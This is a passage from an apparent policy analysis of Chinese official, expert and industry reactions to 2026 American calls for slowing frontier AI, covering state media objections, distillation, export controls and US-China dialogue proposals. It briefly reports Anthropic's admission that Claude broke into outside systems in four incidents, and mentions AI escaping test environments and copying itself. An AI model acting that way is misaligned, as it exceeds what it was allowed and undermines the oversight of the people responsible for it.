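State media then quoted experts. Stan names three from the *Global Times* report, and the newspaper quoted others in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen Qingrui, 2026) on 14 September and *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) on 16 September. People in the industry also commented, including Liu Shengyu, who works at DeepSeek and whose viral post was translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), and Eric Xu, Huawei's chairman, whose view was reported in *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026). Commentary continued through the autumn, with *U.S. "AI Doomsday* (Zhou, 2026) in October and the *Global Times* article *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI* at the end of November.

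The table sorts their objections and the official ones into four kinds. The objections are that the proposer wants something other than safety (motive), that the plan cannot work (feasibility), that its terms burden China (fairness), and that slowing down is unnecessary or not worth the drawbacks (need).

| Speaker | Objection | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| *Global Times* editorial | Talk of safety hides provisions to contain China | Motive |
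| Guo Jiakun, Foreign Ministry | Scaremongering and confrontation disrupt global governance | Feasibility |
| *Global Times* and *China Daily* | The plan shuts China out of international governance | Fairness |
| The same | Americans smear China to get controls, spending and protection from competitors | Motive |
| Xiang Ligang, technology policy observer | Amodei wants China's cooperation while withholding chips from it | Fairness |
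| Xiao Qian, Tsinghua University | Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models | Motive |
| Liu Shaoshan, Shenzhen robotics researcher | Talk of civilisation's future turns an AI company into "strategic infrastructure" | Motive |
| Xin Qiang, Fudan University | Governance must not lock in existing advantages | Fairness |
| Ma Jihua, telecoms analyst | Leading companies want their competitors to slow down | Motive |
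| The same | No company will really slow down | Feasibility |
| Li Yong, trade researcher | Talk of risk is an excuse for investments that have not paid off in a big lead | Motive |
| Liu Shengyu, DeepSeek | Anthropic would not supply advanced AI to everyone | Motive |
| Eric Xu, Huawei | Chinese laboratories cannot yet perceive the risks and should build faster | Need |
| Zhou Zhou, China Tech Bite newsletter | The real contest is over who gets to define danger | Motive |
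| *Global Times*, late November | Slowing down would be arbitrary, and China already has safety measures | Need |

Eight of the fifteen are about motive. That count is a poor measure of Chinese opinion, because *Global Times* picked most of the speakers and can pick people who agree with it. The count does show what the paper wanted readers to think about.

The article of 16 September goes furthest. Republican leaders had just said that America could not risk a moratorium on AI, the opposite of what Amodei wanted, but the experts in the article concluded that both camps aimed to contain China and keep American dominance. They saw the call for a slowdown as a trick to stop China closing the gap, and the refusal to slow down as a way of staying ahead. An American who argued for either position could not convince these experts that he was sincere, because they would expect an insincere person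 to say the same thing.

Ma Jihua made one testable prediction, that every company wants the others to slow down "while they keep running". By the end of November, Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model, and OpenAI had temporarily suspended some of its training. The delays were short and partly in the companies' interest, but neither company waited for China. Ma's account also fits poorly with Amodei's plan, which slows American companies first and so uses up the lead that Ma supposes they are protecting.

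Two days earlier, the same newspaper had published nearly the opposite complaint. Chen's article described Anthropic's admission that Claude had broken into outside systems in four incidents, and OpenAI's announcement that its model GPT-6 Astra could do severe harm in cyberattacks. Xin Qiang then criticised Washington for letting competition with China push safety and long-term risks aside. So regular readers of *Global Times* would have been told that the dangers are real, that America neglects them, and that the Americans who worry about them have other motives. A Chinese official could still use the first two claims to argue for slower development, as long as he didn't credit the idea to an American.

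The fairness objections are harder to answer, and people with no ties to the Chinese state also raised them. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, a think tank in New York, asked in the Associated Press report what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if America restricts China's access to the chips that frontier work needs. According to the Greek news site Enikos, Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the *Guardian* that China sees AI as a core part of national sovereignty and the calls as an attempt to make the American advantage permanent. A person can agree with either of them and still think Amodei is sincere. His only answer is that a smaller American lead would be more dangerous for everyone, which persuades only people who already prefer an American lead.

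### Two views from Chinese companies

The least official reaction in the table is Liu Shengyu's post of 13 September, published after DeepSeek had released a new model. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes a chip run a model's calculations efficiently, and he expects AI to do it as well as he can within six months to a year. He writes that he keeps building the technology that will end his career because, if he slacked off or sabotaged the training, other companies' models would develop anyway and he would still lose his work. He says he therefore has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

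A coordinated slowdown is supposed to solve this problem. No engineer or company gains by stopping alone, but many might accept a limit that applied to everyone. Yet Liu does not ask for such a limit. He imagines a future in which a few technology companies keep the best AI for a small minority, and he thinks Anthropic is the most likely to bring this about. He concludes that everyone should have cheap and open access to frontier models. His fear had some basis, since Anthropic had already barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services. To win over someone like Liu, advocates of a slowdown would have to specify who gets the technology during and after it.

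Eric Xu's argument is different because it depends on how advanced Chinese AI is. He thinks Chinese laboratories are not yet far enough along to meet the dangers that American laboratories report, and so should "speed up their pace". An Oxford researcher agreed with the premise, according to Stan. It fits the estimates that put Chinese models several months behind, and it concedes that China is behind. But a laboratory can also miss a risk because it has not looked for it, and few Chinese laboratories publish safety tests. The argument is also temporary. If Chinese models are less than a year behind, Chinese laboratories should start to see the same behaviour within a year, and Xu's reasoning would then favour caution.

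### Why officials answered in September

American companies had called for slower development before Amodei's essay. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies all said in June and July that safety might require a deliberate slowdown. Mainstream Chinese media gave this some coverage, but there was no official statement or major policy debate. The September essay drew coverage and an official answer within days.

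The obvious difference is in what the two documents say about China. Anthropic's June report treated the United States and China alike, as countries whose laboratories would both have to take part, while the September essay called China a danger. Sheehan and Zhuang find that the official replies dealt overwhelmingly with how Amodei talks about China and only touched on pacing. They expect this to happen whenever a policy proposal comes with an attack on the Communist Party, because the party will answer the attack.

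But several other things had changed between July and September:

- **Prominence.** Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September with a post accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The post had 172 million views, according to Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed Amodei, and President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown.
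- **The summit.** Trump and Xi planned to meet on 24 September and to discuss the governance of AI.
- **Other quarrels.** The American agencies had just published their accusation about distillation, the state broadcaster had attacked Anthropic around the start of the month, and the Foreign Ministry objected at about this time to what it called "smears" in another Anthropic report.

Prominence explains the timing of the reply well, because Guo was answering a question that some reporter in Beijing was bound to ask after such a week. It explains the content less well, because a ministry that only wanted to respond to a famous proposal could have discussed the proposal. A famous speaker is also not enough to draw a reply. Altman's remarks in July drew none, although he was about as well known then as Amodei was in September. This comparison is limited evidence, though, because the subject was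 smaller news in July.

The summit gave officials reason to reject terms the Americans might propose, but also reason not to spoil the meeting. Guo's mild answer and the much harsher editorials fit a government that was doing both, but they would also fit a spokesman who sticks to general phrases and a tabloid that is usually combative.

The most serious rival explanation is that Chinese officials and state media were already in a dispute with Anthropic when the essay appeared, and might have attacked anything Amodei published that week. But when Anthropic raised the possibility of a pause in June, one month after the paper on American leadership, officials did not attack it, even though the company had long supported chip controls.

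Prominence and the coming summit probably prompted officials to speak, and the China clauses probably supplied most of what they said. There are too few cases to tell how much each factor contributed. A cleaner test would be an equally famous call to slow down that contains nothing hostile to China and comes when the two governments are not otherwise arguing about AI.

Cutting the clauses would not have removed the suspicion either. The Fudan researchers questioned Anthropic's motives in June without mentioning China policy. Much of what Xiao Qian and Li Yong said in September would apply equally to an essay that never mentioned China.

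### Rejection and scepticism

Some foreign observers concluded from the official replies that China had rejected any cooperation on AI safety. Sheehan and Zhuang think this mistakes the reaction of a few official voices for that of the whole country. They describe most of China's technology and policy community as sceptical. Sceptics doubt that Amodei is sincere about pacing or that anyone could carry it out, and they might change their minds if somebody answered those doubts. People who reject pacing on geopolitical grounds, by contrast, will not accept it on any terms that America is likely to offer.

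Sheehan and Zhuang's evidence comes partly from the technology and business press, where much of the coverage was factual, tracking which executives supported pacing and describing the different camps. The rest comes from conversations in which some influential members of China's AI policy community said they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one possible response. They caution that this community is in no way embracing the idea.

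Private conversations are limited evidence. People who talk to an American think tank are probably friendlier to cooperation than their colleagues, and a private remark commits nobody. But these people had little to gain by showing interest in an idea that state media had just condemned, so their interest is more believable than a public statement for or against it. Factual coverage is weaker evidence, since an editor may choose it just to avoid trouble.

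The reception was also similar to the one in America, as Sheehan and Zhuang note. Trump called the effort to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, thought that AI companies could regulate themselves. Chinese people who doubt that a slowdown is feasible can therefore quote the American government. Amodei's second and third steps both need the US government's help, which it was not offering in September.

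Enikos reports that Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI in Beijing, told the *Guardian* that Amodei and the Chinese government have more in common than one might suppose. He said this the week China published version 3.0 of its safety framework. They agree about the danger, but that agreement does not extend to Amodei's remedy.

By late November, *Global Times* was presenting the slowdown less as a plot against China than as an American problem that China did not share. A columnist in the *New York Times* had predicted that China would soon panic about AI and clamp down on its own companies, so American researchers who feared losing the race only had to wait. *Global Times* called this fiction. It described America as "mired" in a debate about whether to slow AI arbitrarily, and China as calmly combining development with safety measures.

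### The Hong Kong forum

On 2 December 2026, several of China's most senior AI advisers publicly discussed the question at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore hosted the forum jointly. The *South China Morning Post* reported the debate the next day. Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, and Faisal relayed its account.

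Two days earlier, Amodei and Altman had both written in new essays that their companies had slowed internal work, in OpenAI's case "at a real competitive cost". Amodei's reasons for Anthropic's delay were practical and included fixing more than 18,000 internal security issues and protecting its model weights from theft. So the speakers in Hong Kong could not say, as Ma had in September, that nobody would really slow down.

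Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict it "simply because of one concern or another." He said regulators should instead make AI systems trustworthy, but he would allow restrictions on systems that can go beyond their original design or change their own goals.

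The first half of Gao's statement repeats the party's line that development is the first priority, so he may have been stating a political premise more than a conclusion about AI. His exception is more interesting because a model that builds its own successor without human direction could well go beyond its original design, and Amodei wants a speed limit on that process. The two men would still disagree about when to act, since Gao would restrict particular systems that have the dangerous ability, while Amodei would slow the work that leads up to it.

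Gong Ke, who heads an institute that studies China's AI development strategy, thinks evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests. He said people can control AI because it is an engineered system. He compared it to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and wanted the law to require companies to report incidents.

Gong's comparison supports Amodei's case more than Gong seems to intend. A new aircraft model cannot carry passengers until regulators have certified it, which can take years, and regulators can ground a whole fleet after a crash. A rule that makes AI companies wait until somebody has checked a new AI model is similar. Trusting market forces is also odd here, because Amodei's complaint is that commercial pressure makes companies skip precautions. Gong's demand for evidence is stronger. He can reasonably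 ask what a wait of 60 or 90 days would achieve, and mandatory incident reports would help answer that.

Xue Lan of Tsinghua moderated the discussion and was the most cautious of the three. He thinks recursive self-improvement has already begun in the industry, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish report *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. But he would rather constantly monitor how models behave than slow their development. He also warned that a company may not know in advance when one of its models will cross the limits set for it.

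Xue's warning is an objection to the feasibility of the American plans, and it applies most strongly to Altman's. He wants developers to prove their safeguards before crossing a threshold, which they cannot do if they discover the threshold only afterwards. The objection applies less to a fixed waiting period like Amodei's, because it gives people time to examine a new model, including for abilities that nobody predicted, before they use it to build the next one.

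None of the three relied on chip controls or on Amodei's remarks about the Communist Party, although his new essay again tied cooperation with China to keeping the controls. Their main reasons would apply equally to the same proposal from someone in a third country such as Brazil. This is the best evidence that better wording alone would not persuade China, but it is not conclusive. People often give respectable reasons for a position they hold on other grounds, and speakers at an international conference have more reason to argue on the merits than experts whom *Global Times* asks for comment. The three were also advisers, so their refusal does not bind the government or the companies.

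Gao's and Xue's positions are also hard to reconcile. Gao would restrict development only where a system might change its own goals or outgrow its design, so regulators would have to recognise such a system early enough to stop it. If Xue is right, even the company that built the system may not be able to tell them whether it poses that risk.

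## What China would gain or lose by slowing, and what it has agreed to discuss

Besides the objections raised in Hong Kong, China has material reasons to keep developing AI quickly, and a more politely worded proposal would not remove them. But how strongly these reasons count against a slowdown depends on whether it binds both China and the United States or only Americans observe it, and some hardly count against one at all.

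### Interests that wording does not change

China is behind and wants to catch up. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, asks why the Chinese would agree to slow down if they don't think a crisis is near. He writes that Chinese companies also work on recursive self-improvement, but they have little computing power and progress more slowly, so they believe AI that might escape human control is still a long way off. Policymakers seem to agree. A mutual slowdown would therefore slow China's progress now to protect it from a danger it expects much later. If only the Americans slowed, China would give up nothing and might catch up.

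People disagree about how far China trails the United States in AI. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) cites Stanford's finding that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026. Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu, warns in eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* that the gap may be widening, because American companies keep many of their models unreleased. Both can be right, since Stanford compares publicly available models. A Chinese official who relies on Stanford's figure will easily suspect that Americans want to stop just before China catches up.

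Many Chinese laboratories have too little computing power for extensive safety training and have concentrated on capability instead, according to industry observers whom Hajdari cites. But part of this shortage is Beijing's own choice. In December 2025 President Trump signalled that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, and the US Commerce Department reportedly licensed some buyers. Yet no chips had reportedly arrived when the American think tank CSIS reviewed the matter, because the Communist Party had restricted purchases (CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*). China's security hawks want American chips only until China can supply its own, according to a contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. An American offer of chips in return for safety measures would therefore be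 worth less to Beijing than it looks. A mutual slowdown could even help China by giving its chipmakers longer to improve, provided that Washington did not use the same time to tighten export controls.

Of China's goals for AI, economic growth conflicts least with slower frontier development. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* reports that panellists from Tencent, Moonshot AI and a Chinese research institute broadly agreed that China treats AI more as a productivity upgrade for the whole economy than as a race for AGI or ever larger models. One panellist, Gong Ke, later argued in Hong Kong against a slowdown. Factories can adopt models that already exist, so a year without a stronger one would do little harm to the "AI+" plan. Several years without one would do more harm, because the plan could not extend to work that AI still does badly.

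Open-weight models give China influence abroad. The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, describes Beijing's support for them as a hedge against American chip bans, a way to widen the market for Chinese AI chips, and a way to spread Chinese technical standards in developing countries. Tech Policy Press points out that companies short of chips struggle to serve many users while training their next models. If they publish the weights, other people can run the models. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) think, in *Beyond DeepSeek*, that wide adoption of these models may change which countries rely on whose technology. A mutual limit on training would not affect this influence, but one on publishing the weights of dangerous models would fall mostly on China, because American companies already keep their best models closed.

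China's remaining interest is its international rank. *America First* notes that Chinese leaders have publicly opposed "new historical injustices" in AI, and American officials sometimes feed the fear of a permanent hierarchy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's talk of getting Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack" reminded an essayist at openDemocracy of the Opium Wars.

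A slowdown's effect on China's rank depends on its design. If companies in both countries wait 90 days between models, a seven-month gap stays at about seven months. If both accept a ceiling, the country behind can keep advancing until it reaches the ceiling too. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the largest training runs behind released Chinese models used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations as of October. That is a fifth of 10²⁶, a threshold that American rules have used for the most powerful models. A ceiling at that level would not yet have stopped any released Chinese model. A Chinese negotiator who worries about rank ought to prefer something like OpenAI's ceiling to Amodei's wait, although OpenAI wants its ceiling to rise over time.

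### What an American delay would do to China

Chan assumes that American companies cannot slow down alone, but an essay in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, argues that they probably could, because Chinese progress partly depends on theirs. It calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. One form is distillation. Chinese laboratories also copy efficiency gains that Americans have already proven, buy training data and simulated tasks a few months later for much less, read published research, and may benefit from theft.

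The estimate has three steps:

1. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average.
2. IFP, a Washington think tank, calculates that the top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power, this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months.
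3. IFP estimates that distillation wins back about 6.5 of those months.

That leaves China 6.5 months behind, close to Epoch's figure, or 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work closely. The essay suggests that the true lead is about two months longer than Epoch's figure, because American companies often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

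If American companies kept developing at full speed but released each new model six months later than they do today, Chinese laboratories would have only older models to learn from. The table starts from an American lead of 6.5 months and shows what happens if the delay sets Chinese laboratories back by zero, three or six months.

| Progress China loses | Lead of the best released American model | Lead of the best American model in-house |
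|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Three months | 3.5 months | 9.5 months |
| Six months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |

The bottom row is the ChinaTalk essay's own example. Even in the top row, the Americans keep their real lead. But customers can only use released models, so Chinese products might look nearly as good as American ones even if Chinese laboratories got no closer to the frontier or fell further behind it. The essay doubts that Chinese companies would gain much of the revenue American companies lost.

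The result depends most on the assumption that American laboratories keep training at full speed. If they do, the delay is not a slowdown and does not limit recursive self-improvement. If they trained at half speed for those six months, they would lose about three months of their in-house lead.

The bottom row also assumes that Chinese laboratories learn only from released models. Theft, gossip and published research would continue during a delay, so six months is close to the most they could lose. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If so, China may already be falling towards a 13-month gap, and delaying releases would set it back little further. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round the defences, and companies cannot easily hide the steps a coding agent takes on a customer's machine.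 The essay suggests that coding is where China has learned most from released models. Coding is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research and for hacking.

The same figures can be used to estimate how much of their lead American laboratories would lose in a real slowdown. Sixteen is four doublings, so if every doubling of computing power is worth the same, each is worth 3.25 months. Laboratories that gave up half their computing power would lose 3.25 months and stay ahead. If they gave up three quarters, they would lose 6.5 months, their entire present lead. The essay concludes that such limits would use up a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it, which holds only if the limits are moderate.

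All of this rests on thin evidence about distillation, some from experiments that DeepSeek published with R1. *America First* argues similarly, but without numbers, that laboratories that depend on the leader for progress will not necessarily overtake it when it slows. The cycling comparison can also support the opposite conclusion, because the rider who has saved energy behind the leader often wins the sprint. Chinese laboratories have able engineers of their own, and nobody knows how fast they would progress without a leader to follow.

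### What Chinese companies and ministries already hold back

Chinese companies have begun to restrict some of their models, but not in ways that slow the training of stronger ones. On 14 August 2026 Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, launched GLM-5.3 through its own services and withheld the weights for about two weeks of safety evaluation. According to MyBigPlunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, the model's hacking ability improved faster than the company expected, and its score on the ExploitBench benchmark rose from 24.4% to 54.4% with no change to the base model. Zhipu then published the weights as promised. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026) reports that the licence requires some large hosting companies to pass a security review. The staged release gave Zhipu time to find problems before publishing weights it could not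 recall, but customers could use the hosted version from the first day.

In October Moonshot AI removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. The restricted model still did better than its predecessor, and nobody outside the company has verified the results. Moonshot deliberately gave up some capability, which is more than a delay. But it promised only not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed American models, Moonshot can easily keep the promise while it trails them, and the promise allows more hacking ability whenever an American model improves.

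The government's main step came on 16 October, when the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of exports that China bans or licenses. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the ban would cover AI that is very good at writing malicious code, escaping test environments and copying itself. Exporters would need a licence for the weights and source code of frontier models. A model would count as frontier if it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), or placed in the world's top ten on a public ranking.

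A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said the draft export controls on AI would prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The Hong Kong news service etnet reports that the ministry also promised easier terms for members of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and offered other countries dialogue about loss of control over AI on the basis of mutual respect and equality. ChinaTalk, which analyzed the draft closely, says the controls on frontier models mainly protect intellectual property.

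The exceptions are broad. Companies could still sell access to a restricted model through an app or website, technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and open-source releases would get automatic licences. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the new registration within a week, according to a post linked to the state broadcaster and cited in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). The law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the list was still a draft on 20 November, although exporters already had to register.

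None of this limits what a company may train inside China. The draft could even speed up releases, because it gives companies an incentive to publish large models before the rule is final and so escape it, according to ChinaTalk. The Straits Times report predicts slower releases in the longer run, since more models would need licences as developers build bigger ones. The controls were not a response to Amodei. Officials had been privately discussing restrictions on foreign access to the best Chinese models since June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026).

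Still, the draft would make a later slowdown easier to enforce. Regulators would have to know how many operations went into training a model before it left the country, and that is much of the information they would need to cap training. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations first appeared in a 2023 American executive order. The commerce ministry said it had consulted international practice, so Chinese officials will evidently borrow an American safety threshold when it serves their purpose.

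### The forecast that Beijing will clamp down by itself

The November 2026 *New York Times* column "China's A.I. Freak out Is Coming. Just Wait." predicted that Beijing would restrain its own companies, according to a hostile summary in *Global Times*. If the forecast is right, the United States could slow first without any agreement.

China's record of regulating AI gives the forecast some support. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that the balance between control and growth moves in cycles, depending on how China sees its own technological and economic position. For example, China softened its rules on generative AI in 2023, when Chinese companies were well behind OpenAI. If that pattern holds, China would be more likely to tighten its rules once it felt it had nearly caught up. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* asks what Xi will do when a Chinese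 laboratory matches Claude Mythos, the model whose hacking ability led the White House to introduce what the essay describes as licensing in all but name. In June, Tang Jie predicted that a Chinese laboratory would match Mythos before the end of the year.

*Global Times* replied that there is no "freak out" in China "now or on the horizon", and that this is "simply not how China's governance works". It also warned that hawks in Washington could use the American dispute over AI to tighten chip controls, and concluded that China should work harder on its own chips and AI.

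This is more a denial of panic than of tighter control. The October export rules tightened control, but officials introduced them calmly and exempted most of the industry. As a guest on the Sinica Podcast put it, the state is trying to balance competitive models, cybersecurity and controllability. A Chinese Mythos would probably lead it to give more weight to the last two. But Chinese AI rules have so far dealt with releases and content, so a clampdown would most likely restrict who can use or download such a model. The company could go on training the next one. Americans who wait for Beijing to panic might therefore see fewer Chinese releases without any slowdown in Chinese development.

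### The talks and their two names

In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, someone who worked on the Biden administration's first request to discuss AI risk recalls that Beijing was reluctant because of growing competition and American export controls. By the same account, Beijing later agreed after seeing that other countries expected leadership from the two powers and that talking had little downside for China. The export controls were still in place, so they did not prevent talks, at least while the talks required little of Beijing.

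After meeting in Geneva in May 2024 and agreeing later that year to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, the US and China held no formal discussions of AI risks for about two years. According to AI Safety in China, Xi spoke of "good prospects for cooperation" in AI when he met Trump on the sidelines of the 2025 APEC summit. Claude Mythos then gave both governments something specific to worry about. Chinese officials at first treated its abilities as hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access, but became concerned that powerful agents could threaten China too, according to a DigiChina contributor. On the eve of Trump's visit to Beijing, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) suggested that new talks could succeed where earlier ones had failed.

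Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, the Foreign Ministry's Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted the dialogue to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state actors, and expected it to begin within four to eight weeks. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had a broader idea, saying that the two sides should "check brakes before setting off" (AI Safety in China, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). But the summit produced no schedule, working group or signed text, according to The Next Web.

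In its account of the summit, a centre at Fudan University noted that Anthropic published *2028*, its paper on keeping the American lead, on 14 May while the leaders were meeting. It also noted that a congressional committee had advanced a bill to further restrict China's access to chipmaking tools. On 1 June *People's Daily* welcomed cooperation on AI but attached conditions (Trivium China, *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions*, 2026).

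After Trump and Xi met again in September, the two governments launched a consultation framework and a crisis communication line for advanced AI, according to The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry*. Washington announced the arrangement on 25 September as a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and presented the term as agreed, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but its own statement the next day referred to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

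The American name suggests that the subject is AI more capable than people. A Chinese official who used it would seem to accept that the talks are mainly about such systems and that such systems are near, which Chinese policymakers apparently doubt. The Chinese name is broad enough to include chips, open-weight models and help for developing countries. It also lets Beijing present the talks at home as ordinary diplomacy between two AI powers. Chinese diplomats praised the American name but did not use it, which avoided a quarrel without conceding anything.

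This worked because the name did not commit either government to giving up anything important. Both could want a crisis line whether or not they expected superintelligence. Letting each side use its own name would be harder in talks on a training limit, because negotiators would have to agree on exactly which models it covered. The Americans could also come prepared to discuss dangerous models while the Chinese came prepared to discuss technology restrictions.

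The next exchange was due by November, when China chaired the APEC summit with AI on the agenda. Neither government appears to have announced a session of the dialogue at the summit or in the weeks after it, up to early December. Officials may have met privately, and a crisis line can exist without public meetings. But the timetable seems to have slipped before. Bessent had expected talks to start by mid-July at the latest, and the two governments didn't launch their framework until September.

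### What each proposal asks and concedes

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, July 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", the most developed alternative to Amodei's plan. Each country would make its own AI safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. Experts would exchange ways of testing whether a model can, for instance, design a new pathogen or evade human control. Some of this knowledge also helps people build stronger models, so Sheehan would share techniques that improve safety much more than capability, such as one that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. Americans could also learn from China, which has registered and tested models for years without, in his view, dramatically slowing innovation.

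Sheehan's approach doesn't require trust. American officials could not rely on a Chinese counterpart's claim to take a risk seriously, but over a long technical conversation they would notice whether his side had thought about it. Sheehan rules out easing chip controls in exchange for Chinese safety measures, because he thinks a government that adopts such measures as a half-hearted concession will carry them out badly. He would walk away from talks if Chinese officials wanted only that exchange.

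When the talks were announced in May, several Chinese experts described what they would accept, and AI Safety in China collected their views. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who would question Anthropic's motives in September, called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and asked for narrow cooperation on shared risks. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted the two countries to extend their agreement on nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers and the United Nations. Cai Cuihong of Fudan asked for reciprocity and said global governance must not be limited to technological powers. None of them speaks for the government, and they were responding to the prospect of talks, not to Sheehan's later article.

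| Proposal | What it asks of Beijing | What it concedes | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown under American leadership | Stay behind under chip controls and join the rules later | American companies slow first | Experts in *Global Times* call it containment (Qi) |
| AI safety in parallel | Make its own models safer and explain how | No binding limits, shared testing methods | Xiao wanted technical exchanges and "joint or parallel" exercises (AI Safety in China) |
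| Incident notification | Tell Washington about serious AI accidents | The same information from America | Xiao and Cai in favour; the governments agreed on a crisis line |
| UN-centred body | Accept rules that many countries write | An equal seat for China and a voice for developing countries | Sun and Cai in favour; Xi also launched a separate organisation |
| Mutual verified limits | Cap its own development and let others check | The same cap and checks on American companies | Sun wants agreed red lines in nuclear command; no official answer to a cap on training |

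Chinese responses are warmer when the request is smaller. The largest request, a slowdown under American leadership, meets open hostility, which Russian state media helped to spread. Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026) republished the *Global Times* experts' comments on 24 September, the day of the summit. Yet the same experts asked major economies to coordinate more, so they left room for some other arrangement.

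Sheehan's approach avoids much of what they disliked. It doesn't make China wait for a larger American lead, and it treats Chinese regulators as people with something to teach. Cai's condition would still apply. She said China would not accept being "folded passively" into American frameworks for assessing risk, and Americans currently have most of the technical tests. The larger weakness is that parallel safety work doesn't necessarily slow AI development, because a company can test a model thoroughly and begin training the next one the same week. Sheehan says the approach may not be enough.

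Incident notification is the easiest to justify to a suspicious public, because each side protects itself by taking part. Xiao warned that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. An early call could prevent that mistake, but it would come after something had already gone wrong.

A UN-centred body appeals to Chinese experts for reasons of status as well as safety. But the organisation Xi launched in Shanghai in July is China's own project. Hajdari reports that its 29 founding members include Russia and Brazil but not the United States, Britain or the European Union, and that Chinese ministries supply its staff. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. Governments that join to get more AI are unlikely to ask China to slow down, so Beijing could easily support such a body.

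Mutual verified limits are the only item in the table that would slow both countries on equal terms, and they would meet CCTV's demand that any rules bind American companies. But equal terms may not be enough to win China's agreement. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build up nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." A Chinese official who remembers the Cold War this way may see a fair treaty as a step toward losing to America.

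Both sides would find it difficult to check compliance. Chinese regulators answer to the party, so Americans would be unlikely to accept their word, and Beijing would have to admit foreign inspectors or find a technical substitute. Many Americans also doubt that Beijing would negotiate honestly. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire expects no good faith on AI safety and recommends a narrow dialogue with "maximum pressure" through export controls. No American government has publicly offered China equal, verified limits on frontier training, so we can only guess how Beijing would respond.
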